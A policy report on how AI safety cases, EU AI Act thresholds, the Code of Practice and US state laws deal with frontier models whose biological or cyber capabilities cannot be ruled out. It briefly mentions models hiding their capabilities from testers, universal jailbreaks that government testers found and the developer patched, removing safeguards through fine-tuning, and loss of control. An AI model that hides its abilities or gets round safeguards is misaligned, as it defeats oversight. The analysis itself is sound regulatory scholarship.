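# Regulatory obligations for AI models whose dangerous capabilities cannot be excluded

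## Why developers can no longer show that a model is incapable

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They write software, answer difficult scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Some of these abilities are dangerous if misused. A model that helps a virologist rescue a failed experiment might also help an amateur make a virus, and one that helps software owners find flaws in their code might also help thieves find them. Developers therefore test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and for some years the only reassuring result was that a model failed the tests.

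Governments have begun to write rules for the companies that build these models, mainly the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Britain and the United States also run government institutes that test models. The effect of any such rule depends on what developers can prove, and that changed in 2025. Leading developers began to say they could not rule out that a new model would help with a biological weapon, and they relied on protective measures when they released it.

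### The inability argument

Safety engineers make this kind of proof with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted it to AI in *Safety Cases*, and much of the current vocabulary comes from their work. They wrote in March 2024 that existing systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any plausible setting, but that assessment is now out of date.

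An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because tests show it cannot do the dangerous thing, even with every safeguard removed. With a biological weapon as the example, it runs like this:

1. Testers describe a threat. A terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a weapon.
2. They find a task that the model would have to manage for the threat to be real. Testing the real thing would be dangerous, so they use a harmless stand-in, a "proxy task", such as answering questions about weapons development.
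3. They test the model on the task and try hard to draw out its best performance, for instance by training it further on worked examples.
4. The model scores low.
5. They conclude that it cannot carry out the threat.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. The testers assume that a model that can carry out the threat can also do the proxy task, so they conclude from a low score on the proxy task that the model cannot carry out the threat. This inference is valid as long as the assumption holds and the low score reflects the model's real ability.

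*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same argument to cyberattacks. Its sample threat is a technically minded non-expert who uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. The model passes as safe if it cannot raise the non-expert to the next tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues deliberately chose the easiest threats, reasoning that a model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

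Even when a model scores low on tests, the argument that it is incapable has weaknesses, which Clymer and colleagues examined. One successful demonstration is enough to show that a model has a capability, but to show that it lacks one, testers must rule out that better prompts or surrounding software would reveal it, or that an advanced model is hiding it. They must also match the ingenuity of everyone who will later use the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore proposed that a developer show its model falls far short of the danger, so that a few errors would not matter. This works only while models are weak, so they rated the method "weak" in scalability. Seven months later, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contained the same forecast, that early safety cases would probably rest on inability and later ones would need some other argument.

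### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that developers can no longer use it to show that a model lacks a capability. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Human experts average 22.1% on it, and Anthropic had used that score as its threshold for concern. By May 2025 the company considered the test saturated because even its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored above the experts.

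In the notation above, a high score establishes P. We assume that T implies P, but the reverse does not follow, so the score does not establish T. A model may answer troubleshooting questions better than a virologist and still be of little use to an amateur in a lab. A high score therefore leaves the developer without evidence that the model is safe, but does not prove that it is dangerous.

Developers can respond with a harder test, but this weakens the second step of the argument. As the proxy task gets harder, it becomes less plausible that the threat requires it, so a failing score proves less. In July 2025 OpenAI tested its models on questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. All of them beat the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile (63%), but none beat the consensus of the experts (80%). Falling short of that consensus does not show that a model cannot help a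 novice, since a would-be attacker may need far less knowledge.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic met this problem when it prepared to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary company policy, ties levels of protection to capability thresholds. The threshold in question concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that threshold needs the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model, contains these results among others:

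| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in which people draft a plan for acquiring a weapon | Up to 2.8 times the unaided score: acceptable. 5 times or more: significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 |
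| DNA designs that evade screening by suppliers | One complete, workable design that evades several screening methods | None |

The results are mixed. In the planning trial, the ratio of aided to unaided scores stayed below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant made critical errors that would have spoiled the plan. But each group had only eight to ten people. The average score was 25% without the model and 63% with it, each give or take 13 points, and the ratio would have passed 2.8 if the unaided group had averaged 22%. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to exclude the danger.

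In precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as having a dangerous capability because it cannot show that the capability is absent. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that under the company's policy, stricter measures apply when a model reaches a threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. When Anthropic activated these measures for a model, it called the step precautionary, said it was still evaluating whether the model needed them, and kept open a return to the lower level.

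OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and operates a computer. Its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) conceded that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but OpenAI applied the rating anyway. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any single test showing the change. OpenAI also described its test results as a lower bound on what the model could do. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, commended the decision as an example to other developers.

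The exception soon became routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats the wording almost exactly. OpenAI also extended "High" safeguards to cybersecurity, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the company's first general-purpose model with them. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with novel ones. Developers still argue that their models lack the most extreme capabilities, but they no longer argue this for the level below.

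Precautionary classification is convenient as well as cautious. A developer that assumes its model has dangerous capabilities no longer has to determine what the model can do, and safety then depends entirely on the safeguards.

### A laboratory trial that found little effect

The developers may have been too pessimistic. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and whether such tests measure an amateur's real chances of making a weapon. Most of these tests are done on paper or on a screen. The best evidence from a physical laboratory is in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

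The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them up to eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without instruction. The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Claude Opus 4 series, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

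The main measure was completion of all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) achieved, a difference well within chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

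The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warn against reading the result as an estimate of the worst case, since both models and users' skill with them keep improving, and the newest model in the trial dates from August 2025. The trial is good evidence against inferring from a model's high test scores that amateurs who use it will be capable, but it is too small to restore the inability argument, even for the models it covered.

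### What safeguards must show instead

A safeguard argument is the claim that a model is safe to release because protective measures keep its dangerous capability from being used. The nearest term in Clymer and colleagues is "control", which they explain with an analogy. A diamond is safe from an infant, who cannot steal it, and from an adult robber who is in jail, but in the robber's case someone has to inspect the jail.

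OpenAI set out to support three claims about ChatGPT agent. The first is that users cannot cause severe harm along the routes the company has studied. The second is that if the model does give dangerous help, the company will notice and respond before the harm occurs. The third is that additional security reduces the risk that someone steals a version of the model without its protections. The first claim mainly concerns universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat the safeguards across many requests, because a weapons project would need weeks or months of help. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks for the same reason and did not try to block every fact a user might extract.

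The evidence for such claims comes from attempts to break the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, using inside information that ordinary attackers would lack. OpenAI patched all seven. This could be evidence that the process works or that other attacks remain undiscovered, and the number found does not settle which. OpenAI acknowledged that unknown universal jailbreaks might surface after release, but it considered the risk small enough because such attacks are hard to find, it bans users who try them, and it expected to fix any that were discovered publicly.

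Unlike a sound low score on a dangerous-capability test, which described the model itself, a safeguard argument depends on the company maintaining its safeguards against attackers who learn. It can therefore fail months after release, even if the model has not changed.

### Small enough for whom?

Calling a risk "small enough" presupposes a limit. Clymer and colleagues included one in their definition of a safety case, which requires the probability of catastrophe during a stated period to be below an acceptable threshold. They gave 0.1% as an example. Goemans and colleagues gave no number because they thought nobody could yet measure such probabilities reliably. They left the choice of level to someone outside the safety case, who would also weigh the model's benefits.

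A law can require an acceptable-risk demonstration, in which developers show, with reasoning and evidence, that the risk left after safeguards is below a stated limit. Or it can create a disclosure regime, in which developers must publish or report what they do about risk but face no limit on the risk itself. Under a pure disclosure regime, a developer could comply fully by describing weak safeguards accurately and following that description. Which kind of law is better remains in dispute.

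OpenAI wrote the standard for ChatGPT agent, which was that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Government testers had attacked the safeguards, but OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided whether they met the standard. It found that they did, based on a report that OpenAI published only in summary. Outsiders could not easily check all of this finding. The critical post *ChatGPT Agent* noted that OpenAI had not said whether its security met the "High" standard, and called any claim that it did "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

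How far a law changes that arrangement depends on whether it limits the risk that remains after safeguards, who sets the limit, who besides the developer checks the evidence, and whether anyone can stop a release.

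## Which models the laws cover, and where proof of incapability still reduces duties

The European and American rules cover a model mainly because of its size, measured by the computation used to train it, which a developer can estimate before it has a model to test. Admitting that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability therefore does not put a developer in a stricter legal class. The admission matters later, when the developer has to decide which protections to apply and what to tell regulators or the public. A few European provisions do let a developer reduce its duties by showing that a model is weak.

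### Thresholds by size

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the amount of training data. The European Commission (2025), the European Union's executive, calls it an imperfect proxy for capability but notes that developers can estimate it fairly easily. It does so in its guidelines on the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

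The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", according to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 51*. Those capabilities make it a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserve their full duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither state's definition of a frontier model mentions dangerous capabilities.

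The European threshold creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, so it is less blunt than the American ones. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models, as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model can meet that definition without being useful to a would-be poisoner, and a less advanced model may still be dangerous. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, and its listed criteria include capability tests, the number of users and access to tools. A small model with alarming test results could be covered this way, but the Commission would first have to conclude that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer's doubt about one capability would not establish that.

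The duty to notify the Commission can arise before anyone can test the finished model. The Commission expects developers to estimate training computation before the main training run begins. A developer whose estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits, or risk a fine.

Size also matters when one company modifies another's model. The modifier takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's safeguards with a little further training would fall far below that threshold, even though it might make the model much more dangerous.

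### The European threshold in 2026

Few models had reached 10^25 operations when the Act passed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, explore thresholds based on capability, and create a fast way for developers to contest the presumption.

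Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold is still 10^25 in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026. Amendments to the Act took effect that day, but they mostly postponed duties for other kinds of AI system. The rules for general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

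An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It was unclear whether items set aside could still be adopted that year. In April, the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (2026).

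New guidance has been limited. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes the AI Office's answers to common questions, including how systemic-risk classification relates to training computation. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises these providers. The main guidelines on scope date from July 2025. They are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms that they will guide enforcement. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

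A higher threshold would cover fewer models on the same basis. Criteria based on capability could change that basis, but the Commission apparently chose to postpone work on them.

### Arguing that a large model poses no systemic risk

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider above the threshold may seek an exemption at the start only by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated.

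The Commission's guidelines describe two ways a provider can argue that its model should leave the class. It can say that the model lacks high-impact capabilities because it lags behind the most advanced models. It should support this with benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tools. The provider must produce the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Alternatively, a provider can concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards, whether in place or planned, as grounds for leaving the class, although developers now rely most on arguments of this kind. On the Commission's reading, a model that is safe only because of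 its safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

The provider's duties all continue while the Commission considers the argument. Before the Commission rejects it, the provider may see a draft of the decision and respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or the original information proves wrong.

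The inability argument is poorly suited to this procedure. A developer that proves its newest model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon must still answer for other systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, if the model is otherwise at the frontier. A developer that cannot exclude biological help but can show that its model is well behind the competition has a stronger case. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time and assesses it at the date of notification. A model released in 2027 with the abilities of the best 2025 models would be as useful to an attacker as they were, yet its developer could argue that it no longer belongs in the class. The Commission could still designate the model under its other criteria, but would not have to.

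### Ruling a risk out under the Code

Most developers in the class will stay in it. Those that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the remaining concessions for them are in its safety chapter. Much of that chapter calls for state-of-the-art methods, but recital (a) relaxes this expectation where "systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by less advanced means.

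For instance, if a small model scores no better than chance on basic biology questions, its developer could skip a costly trial with human participants but would still have to do the risk assessment. "Conclusively" sets a high standard, and a developer that, as a precaution, classifies its model as dangerous has effectively conceded that it cannot meet that standard for the risk in question.

### Models no more dangerous than an earlier one

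Appendix 2 of the Code is more useful to such a developer because it replaces proof of inability with a comparison to a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office, in which a signatory justifies placing the model on the market. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

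A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it passes three tests:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
2. On relevant, lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, all the new model's scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
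3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

In this appendix, "safe" means that a model's risk is acceptable. A model with dangerous capabilities can therefore count as safe because of its safeguards. Claude Opus 4, for example, meets the date condition, although Anthropic could not rule out that it would help with weapons. It could serve as a reference if it also met the other conditions.

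The developer makes the comparison itself and justifies it in the Model Report. If the new model qualifies on a risk, the developer need not commission outside evaluations for that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from publishing a summary of the Model Report and from the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models. The developer must still assess the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and send the AI Office a Model Report. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

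### Two models at 97%

A hypothetical case illustrates this comparison on a saturated benchmark. A company wants to treat its new model, B, as similarly safe to its older model, A, with regard to biological weapons. It gives both models the same 300 virology questions. The marking key is wrong for nine of them, so someone who answered every question correctly would score 291, or 97%, which is what both models score.

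B's score is no higher than A's, so B passes the score test. But both models score at the ceiling, so the scores cannot show whether B is much more capable than A.

The company may have to go further, because the Code refers to *all* relevant benchmarks that are at least state of the art, and a saturated benchmark arguably no longer qualifies. If a harder set of questions exists and B scores 58% on it against A's 41%, B fails. Now suppose no harder set is available.

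The company still has to consider how someone might use B to cause harm. If A only answers questions but B can also control laboratory software and order materials, B may give an attacker a route that A did not, in which case it would fail the first test. The third test covers changes the company made itself. If it trained B on a large new collection of laboratory protocols, or weakened the filter that blocks dangerous answers, it could foresee a higher risk whatever the benchmark showed.

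In judging scores and differences, the developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough for uncertainty, including measurement error. If the company required a new model to score at least five points below the reference, B would need 92% or less and would fail. This is a sensible precaution, but a margin in percentage points is an odd way to correct for a test on which scores are already near the maximum. It would be better to give such scores no weight. The Code does not settle the matter, because it sets no figure for the margin and accepts equal scores elsewhere in the same appendix.

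The case is harder if A and B share the same design, tools and safeguards, but further training has made B better at diagnosing failed experiments and nobody has measured the improvement. The company foresees no new route to harm and knows of no relevant difference between the models. Only the safety margin could then prevent B from qualifying, and the company chooses the width of that margin.

### Models weaker than one anyone can download

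Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models' parameters against theft and other unauthorised access. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption covers only security, so the developer must still maintain safeguards against misuse by its customers.

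A saturated benchmark works against the developer here because this exemption requires the model to be inferior, and two scores of 97% do not establish that. Under Appendix 2, equal scores are enough. The wording leaves unclear what "capabilities" means for a model that is weaker in general but better at virology. The Code instructs readers to interpret its commitments in light of their aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours comparing the abilities relevant to the danger in question.

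The exemption applies whether or not the downloadable model is safe, and it covers more models as downloadable models improve. If a company released the parameters of a model that could help an amateur make a virus, the Code would no longer impose security duties on other developers for their weaker models, even if those developers could not exclude the same capability in them.

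## How the EU Code makes developers decide whether risk is acceptable

Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, sets general duties for the provider of a model that stays in the systemic-risk class. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It must also report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

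The idea of acceptable risk comes from the Code of Practice, which allows a developer to go ahead only after it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The developer writes the criteria for that decision. Article 55 does not mention acceptable risk and sets no limit on the risk that may remain.

### A voluntary way to comply

Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Following the Code brings no such presumption, and Samwald and colleagues note among the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool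 for compliance*, the Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the Act's requirements. The Commission could still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

Signing the Code has practical advantages. The European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, a signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version.

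The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as it had announced in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act on transparency and copyright. Meta has not signed any of the Code.

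The list of signatories has become shorter. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 in February 2026, and a company called Accexible was on the European Commission's list in April but was gone by September. The Commission gives no reason on its page and warns that new signatures may take time to appear. The seven large developers that the newsletter named as full signatories all remain on the list.

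According to PPC Land, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code creates legal uncertainties and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His objection has some support in Article 55, which mentions neither risk tiers nor safety margins. But a duty to reduce risk must have a limit, and a provider with no criterion for setting that limit would struggle to show that it had done enough.

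Meta and other non-signatories must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission assesses whether those means are adequate. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code, so a company that rejects the Code may still have to explain its compliance by reference to it. The Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they comply.

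According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the assessment.

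The Code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier for malicious people to develop or much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
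- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A developer must keep every systemic risk specified in the Code on its list, even if its model scores poorly on tests of dangerous capabilities. It may conclude later that a given risk is low. It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

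At this stage the Code also invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that incomplete scientific evidence is no reason to ignore a serious danger. Recital (g) recognises the principle's importance for risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data. It concludes only that developers should consider where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify risks. It does not require precautionary classification, which Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025.

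For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. In a biological scenario, for example, someone without laboratory training might consult a chatbot for several months about why his cultures keep dying. The Code sets no minimum number of scenarios and requires only that their number and level of detail be appropriate.

To analyse a risk, the developer gathers information that does not depend on the particular model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. It then models the risk by tracing how each scenario could lead to harm. The Code's examples of suitable tests include trials of how much a model helps people, like the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The Code does not specify how to weigh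 a trial that found little effect against test scores that exceed those of experts.

Finally, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or it can be expressed only in words. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact.

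Allowing verbal estimates is reasonable if nobody can yet measure such probabilities reliably, as Goemans and colleagues thought, because a made-up percentage would be worse. But two people can agree that an attack is "unlikely" while one means a 1% chance and the other means 30%. A verbal estimate is also hard to prove wrong, and a developer can leave it unchanged when new evidence should have changed it.

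### Who sets the limit

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to describe and justify how they will determine whether risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide this. It does not define "acceptable", which leaves signatories to set the criteria themselves.

The main kind of criterion is the systemic risk tier, a level of risk that the developer defines mainly by what the model can do. An invented scale for biological weapons might look like this:

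| Tier | What the model can do | What the developer requires before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain textbook biology | Ordinary usage rules |
| 2 | Significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a known agent | Filters, account bans and protection against theft |
| 3 | Significantly help experts to create a new agent worse than known ones | Access for vetted institutions only |

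The developer must include these tiers in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk, and describe in general terms the protections each tier requires. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why this method ensures that they are.

The developer's tiers must be measurable and must refer to capabilities, though they may also include the model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of risk. If a developer finds tiers unsuitable for a systemic risk, it may choose different criteria, unless the risk is one of the four specified risks.

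Tiers must also be "appropriate", and the Framework as a whole must be state of the art. The glossary ties "appropriate" to the purpose of assessing and reducing risk, whether through best practice or something more advanced. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. A company with much looser tiers than its competitors would therefore have to explain the difference. If all the leading companies chose loose tiers, comparing them would reveal no problem, and a critic would have to argue from the purpose of the Code instead.

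The company also approves its own Framework. It must confirm the document at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A Framework is confirmed once it has received the approvals required by the applicable governance procedures. The company must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Code does not require the Office to approve the tiers first.

The Framework must also describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead. A company could comply by writing that outsiders have no influence except through the results of any outside evaluations.

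The Code divides responsibility for risk within the company into four jobs: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which means checking that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for allocating these jobs and compares the arrangement with practice in other safety-critical industries. A clear division of labour should make it harder for a product team to approve its own model without proper scrutiny, but people whose employer profits from the release can still hold all four jobs.

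The Code therefore requires developers to show that risk is acceptable by a limit they set themselves. In other fields, a regulator or the law often sets at least part of the standard.

### The tier the model has not reached

For each specified risk, the developer's scale must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. On the invented scale, a company could release a tier 2 model behind strong safeguards, but it would also have to claim that the model was below tier 3. That claim is an inability argument of the kind developers abandoned in 2025, but made one level higher. Anthropic's position that Claude Opus 5 might help with known weapons but not with novel ones is the same kind of argument.

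A developer cannot easily use safeguards to support this claim. In risk assessment, the Code generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. If the version without safeguards can help experts design a new pathogen, the model has reached tier 3, no matter how reliably the public version refuses.

Tests for the higher tier may saturate too. The Code has no specific rule for that case, so readers must infer the consequences from its wording.

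The developer could write harder tests, but a low score on them would be weaker evidence of safety than a low score on easier ones, because a model might fail to design a pathogen from scratch and still solve the one problem that an expert team could not.

The developer could instead concede that its model has reached tier 3 and add a tier 4, for models that can complete a whole weapons project with almost no human help. The Code does not limit the number of tiers, and there will nearly always be something a model cannot do. A developer could satisfy the rule this way repeatedly, so the rule would not stop it from releasing increasingly dangerous models. The developer would still have to justify the risk at tier 3, but its justification would now depend on safeguards. The new tier would also have to be measurable, and a realistic test of that ability could itself be dangerous.

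A more doubtful option is to include safeguards in the tier's definition. Because tiers may incorporate risk estimates, a company might define tier 3 as the ability to help create a new pathogen combined with an estimated risk above some figure. A model with that ability could then stay below the tier if its safeguards kept the estimate low. The Code's wording arguably allows this, but the tier would no longer serve as a warning that a model had gained the capability, and the AI Office could reasonably object that this defeats the purpose of tiers.

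If none of these options is available, then under the strict reading the developer cannot complete the determination it needs before it may proceed. It has no measurable tier that the model has not reached, and it may not use other criteria for the four specified risks. A lack of good tests would therefore stop the developer from proceeding even if nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. A firm version of the precautionary principle would support that result, but recital (g) is a weak basis for it.

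The developer seems most likely to add a tier, because that requires the least of it. A more charitable reading is that an unreached tier is mainly a planning device, and adding new ones is how it should work. For each risk with tiers, the developer must estimate in its Framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Together with the description of protections for each tier, this makes the developer plan for the next level before a model reaches it. But a plan that takes effect at tier 3 is of little use if the developer cannot tell when a model has reached that tier.

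The AI Office could settle some of this without a new Code. It may issue guidance on the Code's concepts, and it will review the text at least every two years. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting also recommended a procedure for emergency updates in very rare cases. Signatories already discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. The taskforce's July 2026 meeting covered the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

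### The safety margin, with invented numbers

When developers apply their criteria, they must leave a safety margin that is appropriate to the risk and accounts for three uncertainties. The sources of the risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. And the safeguards may fail because someone gets round them or switches them off.

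Suppose a company expects 1,000 malicious attempts a year to use its model for an attack. Its safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten get through, and 1% of those cause a serious event. The expected number of events is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years on average. The company has set its limit at 0.2, so the model passes on this best estimate. (For one of the four specified risks, the company would have to combine such a limit with capability tiers.)

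Each source of uncertainty can change the result:

| What might go wrong | Attempts stopped | Successful attempts that cause an event | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best estimate) | 99% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Testers underestimated the model | 99% | 2% | 0.2 |
| The model gains better tools after the assessment | 99% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Attackers learn to get round the safeguards | 95% | 1% | 0.5 |

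The largest change comes from the safeguards. If they stop 95% of attempts, 50 get through instead of ten, and the expected number of events is five times as high. If the margin has to cover that possibility, the model fails.

The company decides whether it does. The model meets the limit as long as the safeguards stop at least 98% of attempts. A company that considered 98.5% sufficiently pessimistic would calculate 0.15 events and release the model, while one that allowed for 95% would not release it. Both could say they had applied a safety margin, but they would disagree about whether the margin was appropriate.

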